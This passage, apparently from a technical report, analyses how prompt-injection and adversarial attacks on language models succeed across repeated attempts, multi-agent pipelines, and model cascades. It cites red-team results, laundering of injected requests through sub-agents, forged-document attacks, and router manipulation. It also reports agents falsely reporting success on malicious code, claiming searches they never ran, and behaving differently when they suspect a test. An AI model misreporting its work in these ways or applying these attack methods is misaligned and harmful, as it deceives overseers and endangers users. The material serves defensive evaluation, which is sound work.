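success within *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

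The term (1 − *p*)^*k* is the probability that all *k* attempts fail. With *p* = 1%, an attacker has an even chance of success after 69 attempts and a 95% chance after 299. A success rate that looks negligible for one attempt can therefore be a serious risk when an attacker can script hundreds of attempts in an afternoon.

Published results provide a check on the formula. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security company Gray Swan found that strong attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. From the 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% with ten attempts, which is close to the measured rate, and 99% with a hundred, which is far above it.

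The main reason is probably that some targets are much harder than others. Suppose one target never fails and another fails on 20% of attempts. The average rate is 10%, from which the formula predicts 65% success within ten attempts. But the attacker's actual chance is zero against the first target and 89% against the second, an average of about 45%. Extra attempts don't help against a target that never fails, and they soon become unnecessary against one that fails easily. For any given average rate, differences between targets always lower the average success within *k* attempts, because the curve 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* flattens as the per-attempt rate *p* grows.

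A simple mixture closely matches the reported Opus 4.5 attack success rates of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt has a 7.5% chance of succeeding against 63% of targets and no chance against the other 37%, the average success rates are 4.7%, 34.1% and 63.0%.

The 37% of targets that seem immune may not be. If each of them failed once in 10,000 attempts, the average success rate after a hundred attempts would be 63.3%, too close to 63% for any ordinary test to distinguish. But after 10,000 attempts, the attacker would have succeeded against 86% of all targets instead of 63%. A success curve that has flattened by the hundredth attempt may therefore rise again later.

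Similar attacks can have the same effect as unequal targets. If a hundred attempts are all variations on one idea that the model recognizes, the hundredth is little more likely to succeed than the first, but the formula treats them as a hundred separate chances.

For several of its own tests, Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Its *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 and *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 both include results from Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan. In the table, the formula starts from the success rate for a single attempt. "Thinking" is a setting in which the model reasons at length before it answers. None of these results include extra safeguards on the Claude models.

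| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, coding, thinking | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 10.0% |
| Opus 4.5, coding, no thinking | 0.7% | 200 | 75% | 17.5% |
| Opus 5, coding, thinking | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 13 of 40 scenarios (32.5%) |
| Opus 5, computer use, thinking | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 1 of 14 scenarios (7%) |

The computer-use test, in which the model operates a screen as a person would, is an extreme case. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of those 2,800 attempts, or about 15, succeeded. If all the scenarios had been equally difficult, the successes would have been spread over about nine of them. Instead they all came from one, where roughly one attempt in 13 worked. The 0.54% average therefore greatly understates the risk in that scenario and overstates it in the other 13.

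The insurer's example shows the same pattern in a milder form. Testers made five attempts on each of 200 claims, and 40 of the 1,000 attempts succeeded. From that 4% success rate, the formula predicts that the pipeline would wrongly pay 18.5% of claims, or 37, but it wrongly paid only 30. Some claims were evidently easier to attack than others, and the insurer would want to identify them.

The true success rate can also exceed the formula's estimate, because the formula assumes that later attempts are no better than the first, and an adaptive attacker learns. Against Spotlighting, an attacker who only repeated the ready-made injections would have started from a rate near 1%, while one who revised them ended up above 95%. Unequal targets pull the true rate below the estimate. In the Shade results this effect was clearly larger than that of learning, but that may not hold for another system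 or a more inventive attacker. Testers therefore need to run the repeated attempts and count the successes, because the result can't be calculated from a single-attempt score.

### One model, several success rates

Anthropic soon replaced the 63% figure for Opus 4.5. That figure came from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, a set of attacks that skilled people wrote for a contest and that had worked on several models. In the system card for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic explains that it and Gray Swan had since found and corrected grading mistakes in the benchmark. Anthropic also stopped reporting the part in which the user is the attacker. On the corrected test of indirect injections, attacks on Opus 4.5 had a success rate of 16.5% within 100 attempts.

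The model had not changed. The published figures don't separate the effect of better grading from that of the narrower test, so they don't show how much too high the original 63% was for the attacks it covered. Nasr and colleagues had warned that automatic graders can be unreliable because they are also models, and can make mistakes or be manipulated by an attack themselves.

Results got worse when the attacker changed. In the original computer-use test, Shade never succeeded against Opus 4.5 with thinking, even when given 200 attempts. Anthropic considered the test saturated and asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker. Against the same model, the new attacker succeeded on 28.0% of single attempts and within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases. The earlier 0% had reflected the limits of the attacker. Readers can't tell whether a low success rate comes from a secure system or a weak attack unless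 they know how hard the testers tried.

Opus 4.6 shows how much the task matters as well:

| Test of Opus 4.6, without safeguards | One attempt | More attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, with or without thinking | 0.0% | 0.0% within 200 |
| Computer use, stronger attacker, thinking | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Computer use, stronger attacker, no thinking | 20.0% | 85.7% within 200 |
| Corrected Gray Swan benchmark, thinking | – | 21.7% within 100 |
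| Corrected Gray Swan benchmark, no thinking | – | 14.8% within 100 |

Thinking made the model slightly safer in computer use but less safe on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic could not explain the difference, partly because Gray Swan keeps the benchmark's scenarios private. Anthropic also expects attacks to succeed less often in real use than in the computer-use test, because the stronger attacker's creators had optimized it against Claude, the scenarios were simple, and the model could always find the planted text.

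By the time it released Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic had retired the old benchmark because recent Claude models did too well on it to be told apart. The replacement, also from Gray Swan, has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8. Both models faced the same attacks, so the lower rates are good evidence of an improvement. The 2.0% can't be compared with the 63% for Opus 4.5, because the scenarios, the attacks and the number of attempts all differ.

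The new benchmark is also a static test. Contestants revised their attacks against a group of earlier models, and Gray Swan kept those that worked on many of them, but nobody revised them against Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that this matters when it declines to compare Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro directly with the other models, because contestants had attacked Gemini in the competition.

Even the Shade coding test was only partly adaptive for Opus 5. Gray Swan's attacker had learned from an earlier set of models before the testers used it against the new ones. It succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5, both with thinking. If the attacker had practiced on Opus 4.8, part of that drop could come from its unfamiliarity with Opus 5.

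The ranking was different again when professional red-teamers attacked models working in a web browser. The red-teamers had up to ten attempts at each scenario, and the models ran without extra safeguards.

| Model, with thinking | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | Browser test, share of attempts | Browser test, scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
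| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 29.7% | 71 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.93% | 9 of 129 |

Mythos 5 did better than Sonnet 5 on the benchmark and far worse in the browser. A buyer who needed an assistant to read web pages would have made the wrong choice by looking at the benchmark alone. (Anthropic does not sell its browser products without safeguards, and with its strongest ones switched on, none of the attacks on these three models succeeded.)

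TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that, in OpenAI's own tests of its GPT-5.6 models, indirect injection succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, the most capable version, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Anthropic reports success within 15 attempts of 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. Sol is the easiest of the three to attack in OpenAI's tests and the hardest in Anthropic's. Different attacks or the change from single attempts to 15 could explain the reversal. Anthropic also competes with OpenAI, although Gray Swan built the benchmark with several developers and with government institutes in Britain and the United States.

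What counts as the tested system has also begun to change. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which followed Opus 5, Anthropic reports prompt-injection results that reflect how its products behave. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, the older Opus 4.8 may answer instead. The results therefore describe a small pipeline, which is closer to what customers use but harder to compare with earlier scores for a single model.

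Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that two newer models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, the measured attack success rate could be too low, no matter how skilled the attacker is.

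### What an attack costs

The number of attempts a test should allow depends on the attacker. Anthropic calls its adaptive tests deliberately permissive. An outside attacker usually can't practice on the exact system deployed, and every failed attempt risks detection. A claimant who submits 200 versions of the same invoice will attract attention long before the last one. For an outside attacker, the success rate within five or ten attempts is therefore more realistic than the rate within 200.

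But the limit on attempts is weaker than it looks. Because attacks can transfer between models, attackers can practice on a similar system and submit only the version that worked. They can also share that version with others. If a hundred claimants each submit one tampered invoice, no individual has made a suspicious number of attempts, yet the pipeline has faced a hundred. Jailbreak attempts are also harder to define, because a user can adjust each message to the model's last reply, so one conversation may contain a whole adaptive attack. It therefore makes a large difference whether *k* is the number of messages or the number of conversations.

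It can be useful to measure the difficulty of an attack in dollars instead of attempts, because a dollar figure can include the cost of searching for the attack. Suppose a working attack costs $300 to find against one claims assistant and $15,000 against another. An attacker willing to pay can break either, but calling both "vulnerable" would hide the fiftyfold difference in cost.

An attack's price can be compared with what the attacker stands to gain. Spending $300 makes sense for someone who hopes to collect $5,000 on one false claim, but spending $15,000 does not. If the attack can be reused, the attacker pays for the search only once, so a $15,000 attack that collects $1,000 per claim breaks even on the fifteenth success. Any such estimate would go out of date as attack tools became cheaper.

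## How an attack on one model spreads to the others

Suppose a pipeline has five stages, each stage handles 98% of ordinary inputs correctly, and a mistake at any stage makes the final result wrong. If the stages fail independently, the whole pipeline is right 0.98⁵ = 90.4% of the time. An engineer can calculate this accuracy from tests of the separate stages.

The same arithmetic makes a series of checks look very strong. If the insurer's reader, orchestrator and guard model each independently miss 10% of tampered invoices, only one tampered invoice in 1,000 gets past all three. An attack undermines the assumption of independence because one invoice can affect all three models, and the later ones treat the output of the earlier ones as evidence. If the orchestrator and the guard see only the reader's summary, and it repeats a false claim without any sign of tampering, they have little basis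 for flagging it. The share that gets through may then be closer to one in ten than one in 1,000.

### Errors that several agents share

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted a factual error either in one agent's input or in the input that all the agents shared. They built six kinds of multi-agent system on three Qwen models and asked questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Average accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points when the error was in one agent's input and by 16 to 27 when it was in the shared input, depending on the model. The largest model had the best clean accuracy in every arrangement but still lost 21 to 33 points when the error was in the shared input. They did not search for the most damaging errors, so a real attacker might do more harm.

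Designers often add agents in the hope that the majority will outvote a mistaken one. If five agents are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong 0.9% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time. In *An Outlook on the Opportunities and Challenges of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Tian, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on overlapping data and found that voting helped less as the overlap grew. They note that large language models also share much of their training data. An attack that works on several models at once also makes their errors coincide.

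An extra stage can improve results on clean data but worsen them on corrupted data. Tian and colleagues simulated a pair of agents in which the first picks the most useful genes from a set of 1,000 and the second uses them to classify cells. The second agent's average F1 score was 0.46 with the first agent's help and 0.38 without it. When the researchers corrupted the first agent's data, the score fell to 0.33, lower than without the first agent, although a test on clean data would have favored keeping it.

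Outvoting a bad agent also requires an orchestrator that gives weight to the other agents. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave one of four sub-agents a risky goal and left the other three loyal to the user. When another sub-agent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still acted on the risky one in 72.0% of cases on average, ranging from 48% to 100% across 16 systems. When the orchestrator had to consult all four sub-agents, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. Acting on the risky response did not always cause harm. The Kimi models did so most often but had some of the lowest scores for actual harm.

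### How evidence disappears along the chain

Errors become harder to recognize as later stages rework them, even without an attacker. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a chain of four agents: a researcher that extracts figures from company filings, an analyst that calculates with them, a writer that turns the results into prose, and a reviewer that checks it for consistency. They planted 346 false numbers in the researcher's output. GPT-4o, asked to flag suspicious claims without seeing the filings, caught 72.0% of them at the first stage and 50.9% at the last. By the last stage, a false cost figure had become a growth rate and a sentence about cost pressures.

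In the same experiment, a program compared the numbers with reference data at each of the three handoffs. The three checks caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors. If their misses had been independent, together they would have caught 89.4%. They actually caught 76.9%, barely more than the first check alone, because most errors that escaped the first check also escaped the other two.

With checks at every handoff, 16.2% of the false numbers survived into the final report, compared with 58.4% when the only check came at the end. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the final check, which could detect errors but not correct them. Checking early also lowered the quality of the reports from 4.44 to 3.93 out of 5. In about a third of the cases where a check caught a false number, the number disappeared but the next agent did not replace it with the right one.

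The damage often appears several steps after the error that caused it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed agent runs and finds a median of five recorded steps between the original error and the first visible symptom. Typically, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, and then an agent acted on it.

### How an attacker's request gains credibility

An attacker can exploit the trust between agents. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) describe how a request becomes more credible as it passes from agent to agent, which they call laundering. A sub-agent reads a web page or file that an attacker has written. The text resembles the status reports that agents use to coordinate, so the sub-agent passes it on as information about the task. The orchestrator trusts the report because it came from its own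 sub-agent, and tells another agent to take the step the attacker wanted. Security engineers have long called this a *confused deputy* problem, in which an outsider tricks a program into misusing authority that the outsider lacks.

The researchers tested three open-source multi-agent frameworks with OpenAI and Google models that are now old. Averaged over models, a malicious web page got the systems to run harmful code in 45% to 64% of trials, depending on the orchestrator. Three standard prompt-injection templates succeeded in 0% to 1% of trials. Those templates were static, so adapted versions might have succeeded more often.

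Systems built on GPT-4o never ran harmful code when users asked them to directly, but they ran it in 58% to 90% of trials when the request came through a web page and a sub-agent. A safety test of the model by itself would have missed this problem. In several runs, the coding agent recognized the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered the code to run.

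### A strong orchestrator with a weaker reader

These experiments don't show whether newer models are too careful to be fooled this way, or whether delegation itself causes the failure. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, investigated both questions using Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents. They left the software unmodified and used its built-in mechanism for starting sub-agents.

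The experiment used 180 short fictional passages, each with a question that had two possible answers, such as which of two people designed a treaty. Because the facts were invented, no model could know them from training. The system had to find the answer in a store of files that contained one genuine record, other genuine files and one or more forgeries supporting the wrong answer. Most forgeries had two signs of being fake: they were dated earlier than the record they claimed to correct, and they lacked a catalog reference that every genuine record had. A trial counted as a failure only if the system answered correctly without the forgery and gave the attacker's answer with it.

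In Claude Code, the orchestrator was Opus 5 and the weaker sub-agent was Haiku 4.5. In Codex, they were GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, respectively. The table shows failures out of 180. The "annotation" is a note in which a senior archivist claims that people have misread the record. The "combined" attack adds a correction notice and several files that repeat the false claim.

| Product and forgery | Orchestrator alone | Weaker model alone | Orchestrator with weaker sub-agent | Orchestrator with equal sub-agent |
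|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, annotation | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, combined | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, annotation | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

Opus 5 was almost never fooled when it read the files itself, but it answered 42% of the questions wrong when Haiku read the combined forgery for it. Handing the work to an equally strong model did almost no harm (last column), which suggests that delegation alone was not the cause. Delegating to the weaker model caused no failures in either product when the store contained no forgeries, so the answers were not getting lost in the handoff.

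Wang and Mannby found the same pattern in a small, fully controlled test program they built. Several files repeating a false claim caused no failures in 540 trials when the orchestrators read them directly, 11 in 540 when they used equally capable sub-agents, and 553 in 900 when they used weaker ones. In tests on an issue tracker, a lab notebook and a policy archive, the orchestrator alone never failed, but with a weaker sub-agent it failed on 8, 10 and 14 of 20 questions, respectively.

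The reports that passed between the models in Claude Code suggest part of the reason. When Opus 5 opened the combined forgery itself, it remarked on the missing catalog reference in all 180 runs. When Haiku reported to Opus 5, it mentioned the missing reference in only 96 of 180 runs. Opus 5 then gave the wrong answer in 21 of those 96 runs (22%) and in 54 of the other 84 (64%). Losing the warning seems to matter, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 5 still failed far more often when it received the warning than when it read the file itself. With the annotation, the warning made no clear difference.

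The orchestrator also did less checking when it delegated. It averaged 6.3 steps with its tools when it read the combined forgery itself, and 3.2 when a sub-agent read it. Wang and Mannby suggest that an orchestrator that delegates is still able to verify a claim but no longer has occasion to. They call this a hypothesis because delegation also changes what the orchestrator sees, and they did not test the two effects separately.

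### Is a pipeline only as safe as its weakest agent?

Wang and Mannby's results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that the weakest agent determines the safety of the whole system. With the combined forgery in Claude Code, the pipeline failed 75 times, while its weakest member, Haiku, failed 136 times alone. Haiku's mistakes as the reader also did not predict where the pipeline would fail. The pipeline got wrong 42% of the facts that Haiku alone had missed and 41% of those that Haiku alone had got right. Some of this mismatch is chance, since repeated measurements of the same fact disagreed 13% of the time.

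Other forgeries fooled the orchestrator even when it worked alone, or fooled nobody:

| Product and forgery | Orchestrator alone | Orchestrator with weaker sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, correction notice | 31 | 128 |
| Codex, correction notice | 172 | 180 |
| Claude Code, correction notice without clues | 175 | 173 |
| Codex, correction notice without clues | 180 | 180 |
| Codex, combined | 99 | 122 |
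| Codex, repeated claim | 0 | 0 |

When a forgery contained no clues, the strong model accepted it nearly every time, so using a weaker reader could do little further harm. Codex's orchestrator accepted most correction notices even when they contained clues. The paper's headline figure of two failures in 1,080 trials for orchestrators reading alone excludes these cases. Explicit instructions planted for AI readers failed everywhere the researchers tried them, including with the weaker models. Delegation increases the risk from forgeries that the orchestrator would catch but the weaker reader misses.

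Which model is weakest depends on the attack. In simulated exchanges with no files to search, the researchers compared how 18 models responded to a forged document and to another agent's unsupported assertion. Opus 5 accepted the forged document 91% of the time and Haiku 4.5 accepted it 26% of the time, the reverse of their order in Claude Code. Opus 5 never accepted the unsupported assertion, while Haiku 4.5 did 28% of the time. Across all 18 models, those that resisted one attack tended to give in to the other. An insurer therefore can't identify its most vulnerable model by looking up which one has the lowest general score.

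The effect also disappeared in a code repository, where one quick search was enough to check a claim. Wang and Mannby give no figures for this test, but the result fits their suggestion that delegation does harm by discouraging verification. The danger may also be smaller in software work, the main use of both products, than in the tests on archives of invented facts.

Finally, the researchers forced the orchestrators to delegate. In Claude Code they removed the orchestrator's file tools, and in Codex they told it to use a sub-agent. The failure rates therefore apply when a cheaper model does all the reading, and don't show how often that happens. The paper describes the cheaper sub-agent as the default, but according to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, Claude Code's built-in sub-agent for searching files normally runs on the same model as the main conversation, or on Opus when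 the main model is Fable. Users can choose Haiku instead, and the documentation suggests cheaper models as a way to control costs. It also says that a sub-agent returns only a summary of its work, so an orchestrator that relies on one doesn't normally see the original text.

### When every agent runs on the same model

A pipeline with equally capable agents can still spread an attack. In *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built a system of ten agents in five layers. An orchestrator passes the task to a planner, which divides it among two researchers, an analyst and a coder. A reviewer and a critic check their work, and a summarizer and a validator produce the final answer. In each run, all ten agents used the same model: GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5. Without an attack, the pipeline's accuracy was 0.80.

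The researchers attacked it in four ways:

| Attack | What it exploits | Success rate across models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Agents read outside data and instructions together | 0.61–0.72 |
| Consensus poisoning | The orchestrator accepts one agent's answer or verdict without checking it | 0.79–0.83 |
| Plan hijacking | Nothing forces the agents to complete the plan | 0.81–0.86 |
| Agent substitution | The system doesn't verify which agent sent a message | 0.76–0.78 |

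Accuracy fell under every attack, most sharply under prompt injection. The pipeline rarely recovered. The best recovery rate was 0.22, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 under agent substitution, and every model stayed below 0.10 under prompt injection and plan hijacking. Injected content typically passed through four to six handoffs. Plan hijacking instead made the system treat the job as finished, so most of the agents that might have noticed the problem never ran. Four agents were assigned to review, summarize or validate the work of others, but they seldom repaired the damage.

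The success rates don't show which of the four attacks was most effective, because each attack had its own definition of success. For example, an injection had to cross at least two handoffs without any agent flagging it, while a plan hijacking had to make the system skip more than half of its plan. Bappy and colleagues call prompt injection the most effective attack, although it has the lowest success rate in their results. They also report 1,080 attack runs on 20 tasks, but testing three versions of each of the four attacks on three models would make 720 runs. The low recovery rates are probably more reliable than the small differences between attacks.

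The researchers argue that the architecture determines whether an attack succeeds and that the choice of model hardly matters. This seems to contradict the results for Claude Code and Codex, where replacing one sub-agent changed the failure rate from almost nothing to as much as 42%. Bappy and colleagues instead replaced all ten models at once with another set of ten, so they never paired a careful orchestrator with a careless reader. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was consistently the most robust of their three models, and GPT-5-mini the least. Their results show that none of the three made up for the missing checks, but leave open whether another model could.

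The study also gives a reason to distrust clean runs as evidence of security. The researchers examined 147 recorded runs of agents on ordinary benchmark tasks, all of which had received a perfect security score. In 108 of them, they found errors that an attacker might be able to provoke on purpose, such as an agent claiming to have searched for information when the record showed no search. Nobody had attacked the agents, so the scores may have been correct for those runs, but they did not reflect these weaknesses.

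### Giving the final model the source

Wang and Mannby tested whether showing later models the evidence stops them from repeating an earlier model's error. In their simulated chain of three agents, an attacker argues with a worker, the worker writes a report, and an aggregator uses the report to answer the question without seeing the attack or the source. With an honest worker, five aggregators made no mistakes in 780 trials. With an attacker present, the worker accepted the false claim in 757 trials, and the aggregator repeated it in 751 of them. When the researchers gave the aggregators the genuine source, they made no errors, even though the workers were still wrong.

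The 751 errors are weak evidence of how well the aggregators judge, because in each case the aggregator had only one report and nothing to compare it with. Even a very careful model could hardly have found the right answer. The result does show that a strong final model offers almost no protection if the pipeline gives it only another model's conclusion.

In a real coding product, the advantage of quoting the original record was less clear. Without any defense, one attack succeeded in 15 of 40 trials. It succeeded in 3 of 40 when the sub-agent had to quote the record, 1 of 40 when a warning said the files might be unreliable, and none when the orchestrator was told to read the record itself. With so few trials, the difference between 3 and 1 could easily be chance. The warning is the simplest of these defenses, but the researchers tested it only against static forgeries.

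### The insurer's reader and orchestrator

The insurer's assistant uses the arrangement that did worst in these tests, in which a cheap model reads what outsiders write and a strong model, the orchestrator, decides based on its summary. Suppose a claimant submits a forged notice that a garage has raised its repair estimate, but the notice is dated earlier than the estimate it supposedly replaces. An orchestrator with both documents might detect the discrepancy. If the summary says only that the garage now wants $4,800 instead of $3,000, the orchestrator has no dates to compare. A test in which the orchestrator reads the documents directly would therefore give the insurer a misleadingly good result.

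Using the stronger model as the reader would probably help with forgeries of this kind, but each claim would cost more to process. The insurer could also keep the cheaper reader and attach the original documents to its summary. The source in the three-agent experiment was genuine, however, while much of an insurance file comes from the claimant. The originals would let the orchestrator check the dates, but would also expose it to any hidden instructions. A convincing forgery without internal clues would still get through, as it did in both Claude Code and Codex.

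The orchestrator therefore needs to check the facts that decide a payment against a source the claimant can't write to, such as the garage's own confirmation of its price. The guard model needs the same access, because otherwise it would assess the orchestrator's decision using reasons that came from the reader's summary. Some checks don't need a model. For example, the payment tool can compare the garage's account number with one the insurer obtained independently, so that a forged invoice can't redirect the money just by misleading all three models.

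## Attacks on routers and filters

Every document in the insurer's assistant takes the same route, from the reader to the payment tool. Many other pipelines save money by sending easy inputs to cheap models and hard inputs to expensive ones, so an attacker can do harm by using an input to change the route. Guard models are open to a similar attack, because the input affects what they block.

### How a cascade decides which model answers

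A *cascade* tries a cheap model first. A decision module, usually a small language model, then examines the query and the cheap model's answer, and either returns that answer or passes the query to a stronger model. A *router* picks a model before any has answered. *When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026) cites an early cascade, FrugalGPT, whose developers reported that it cost up to 98.3% less than a single strong model, with only slightly worse results.

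Suppose the insurer uses a cascade in which the cheap model costs 1 cent per claim and the strong one 20 cents. If the cheap model settles 80% of claims, the average cost is 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5 cents, ignoring the decision module. An attacker can get the decision module to accept a wrong answer, so that the claim never reaches the strong model. The attacker can also force needless escalation, which raises the cost of a claim to 21 cents. This is more than the strong model would cost alone, because the insurer pays for both.

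*RerouteGuard* (2026) describes another danger, that a router may send a harmful request to a model with weaker safeguards than the one that would normally receive it. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) mentions that ordinary paying customers may also manipulate the router, by looking for phrasing that gets them the best model at the cheap model's price. If developers retrain the router on its past decisions, these customers can also bias its future choices. The paper recommends routing by information the application controls, such as the type of task and the customer's account, rather than by the user's text. This makes the router harder to manipulate, but it then can't tell an easy claim from a hard one of the same type.

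### Ending the process early

Sun and colleagues attacked 33 cascade configurations on nine datasets, ranging from news classification to arithmetic and harmful requests. Each test set had 200 items. An automatic search chose a short string of text to add to the end of each input. It alternated between making the cheap model answer wrongly and steering the decision module. Because a change that steers the decision module can accidentally correct the cheap model's answer, the search favored changes that kept wrong answers wrong.

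One cascade classified headlines about the price of gold. It used GPT-2 as the small model, Phi-3-medium as the strong one, and BERT, another small language model, as the decision module.

| Part | Accuracy on clean inputs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cascade | 78% | 21% |
| Cheap model alone | 48% | 16% |
| Strong model alone | 76% | 63% |
| Decision module | 86.5% | 18% |

The decision module is correct if it accepts a right answer or escalates a wrong one. With the attack text added, it was correct only 18% of the time, far worse than a coin toss. The same text lowered the strong model's accuracy by only 13 percentage points. The strong model could have corrected many of the cheap model's errors, but the decision module seldom sent it the query. In repeated runs, the cheap model gave the final answer for 45% of clean headlines and 79% of attacked ones.

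Attacking the parts separately did much less damage. In the same set of runs, the cascade's accuracy was 23% when the search targeted both the cheap model and the decision module, 46.5% when it targeted only the decision module, and 69% when it targeted only the cheap model. Accuracy with random text was 69.5%. Attacking the cheap model alone was about as harmful as random text partly because the decision module escalated more of the resulting errors. A tester who attacked one part at a time would have judged the cascade much safer than it was.

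Other cascades also failed badly. The share of harmful requests that one cascade handled safely fell from 97% to 18%. The largest loss of accuracy was on reading-comprehension questions, from 81% to 12.5%. (Sun and colleagues report this as a drop of 84.6%, which is relative to the original score.)

In these tests the attacker had full access to the cheap model and the decision module, and many of the models were small or old. The researchers also took text optimized on the gold-headline cascade and used it unchanged against cascades of commercial models:

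| Cheap model and strong model | Cascade, clean and attacked | Strong model alone, clean and attacked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo and ChatGPT-4o | 93.5%, 76.0% | 94.5%, 87.0% |
| Grok 3 mini and Claude Opus 4.5 | 94.0%, 74.5% | 94.0%, 88.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.0%, 75.5% | 92.0%, 89.0% |

The cascades lost between 15.5 and 19.5 points and the strong models between 3 and 7.5. These were static attacks, so an attacker who could revise the text might do more damage. The models that answered the questions were commercial, but the decision modules were still small open models, so the results don't show how well a commercial decision module would resist. Sun and colleagues' figures show that the attacks on commercial cascades reduced costs by 15% to 45%, as one would expect when the process ends early, although the paper says that costs rose.

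They also suggest that longer cascades are more vulnerable, but the evidence is mixed. The transferred text cut one three-model cascade's accuracy from 76.5% to 13%, and another's only from 77% to 59.5%.

### Must a cascade be worse than its strongest model?

Sun and colleagues argue that under typical conditions a cascade makes more errors than its strongest model would alone, even without an attack. They start by dividing the inputs according to the stage at which the process ends. For a cascade of two models, this gives:

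cascade error − strong model's error = *P*(early stop) × (cheap model's error on early stops − strong model's error on the same inputs)

Inputs that reach the strong model get the same answer in either system, so they don't affect the difference between the two. For a longer cascade, that difference has one term for each stage before the last.

The equation is true by definition. The conclusion also requires that the strong model be at least as accurate as each cheaper model on the inputs where the cascade returns that cheaper model's answer, and more accurate than at least one of them. This condition fails in Sun and colleagues' main example, although they call it mild. On 200 clean headlines, the cascade got 156 right (78%) and the strong model alone got 152 (76%). The cascade stopped at the cheap model for 90 headlines, so the cheap model must have got four more of those right than the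 strong model did. The cheap model was much worse overall, but the decision module had selected headlines that the cheap model handled well.

A difference of four headlines could be chance, and on four other datasets the same cascade scored 0.5 to 1 point below its strong model. But three other cascades that used Phi-3-medium as the strong model also beat it, by up to 3.5 points. Cascades therefore have to be tested to see whether they beat their strongest model on clean data. A buyer who looked only at the clean headlines would have had good reason to choose the cascade, which was cheaper and more accurate.

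The equation is more useful for explaining what the attack changed. Early stops rose from 45% to 79% of headlines. On the headlines where the cheap model's answer was final, it was about 4 points more accurate than the strong model on clean data, but more than 50 points less accurate under attack. An operator can monitor how often the process stops early without knowing any correct answers, and Sun and colleagues recommend watching for abnormal escalation patterns. However, a single tampered claim would not visibly change the number of early stops.

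### Attacks on speed and cost

Accuracy tests can miss forced escalation. If an attacker causes every claim to be sent to the strong model, the insurer's cost rises from 5 to 21 cents per claim, but accuracy may improve.

When Sun and colleagues set their attack to force escalation, accuracy usually fell somewhat, because the added text also confused the strong model. On a test about legal rulings, accuracy fell from 71% to 67.5%, while the share of queries reaching the strong model rose from 54% to 85.5% and the cost rose by 44%. A tester who checked only that accuracy stayed within five points of the clean score would have passed this cascade. On a sentence-writing test with a different cascade, accuracy fell from 93% to 85%, the cost rose by 138%, and the running time more than doubled.

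The most compute an input to a cascade can use is roughly what it takes to run all the models once. Pipelines in which one input can create many jobs have no such limit. In *AESOP*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) attacked five of these pipelines, designed for traffic monitoring, expressway surveillance, wildlife conservation, home appliance alerts and missing-child alerts. In each, a detector finds objects in an image and sends them to specialist models. In the traffic pipeline, for example, the detector sends images of people to a face recognizer and images of cars to a license plate reader.

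The attack first estimates which route through the pipeline could waste the most computation. It then alters the image slightly so that the detector reports many objects that the pipeline sends down that route. When the attacker had full access to the models, this multiplied the computation per image by 329 to about 2,400, depending on the pipeline. Three earlier attacks, aimed only at the detector, multiplied it by at most 117. One of them reduced the total computation in two pipelines, because the extra work it caused at the detector never reached the most compute-intensive models. Stress-testing the detector alone would not have revealed the attack that added the most computation to the pipeline.

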